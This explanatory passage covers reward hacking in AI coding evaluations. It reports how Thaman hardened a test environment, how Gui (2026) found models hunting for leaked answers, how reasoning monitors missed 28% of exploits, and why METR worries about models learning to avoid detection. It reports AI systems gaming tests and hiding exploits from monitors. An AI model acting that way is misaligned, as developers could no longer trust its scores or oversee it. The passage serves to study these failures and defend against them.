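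Repairing a programmed test can reduce exploitation with little effect on how many tasks models solve. Thaman protected the scoring files, restricted what the models could read, checked intermediate steps and randomized some outputs. Exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of tasks solved went from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects later repairs to achieve less as models find subtler exploits.

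A learner can also bring habits from earlier training to a repaired reward. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested recent models in an environment that contained no answers to find. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. The study didn't observe that training. It also deliberately used problems hard enough to provoke exploitation, so it doesn't show how common the habit is in ordinary work. But it suggests that fixing a loophole before the next model trains may be too late if that model starts from weights already shaped by earlier rewards.

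The remaining option is to judge the reward again with each new learner. This needs no assumption about trends or distances, but the designer has to run a full evaluation every time and be able to recognize exploitation. In Thaman's runs, models with readable reasoning gave no explicit justification in that reasoning for 28% of their exploits, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed those exploits.

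METR sees GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating as partly good news, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
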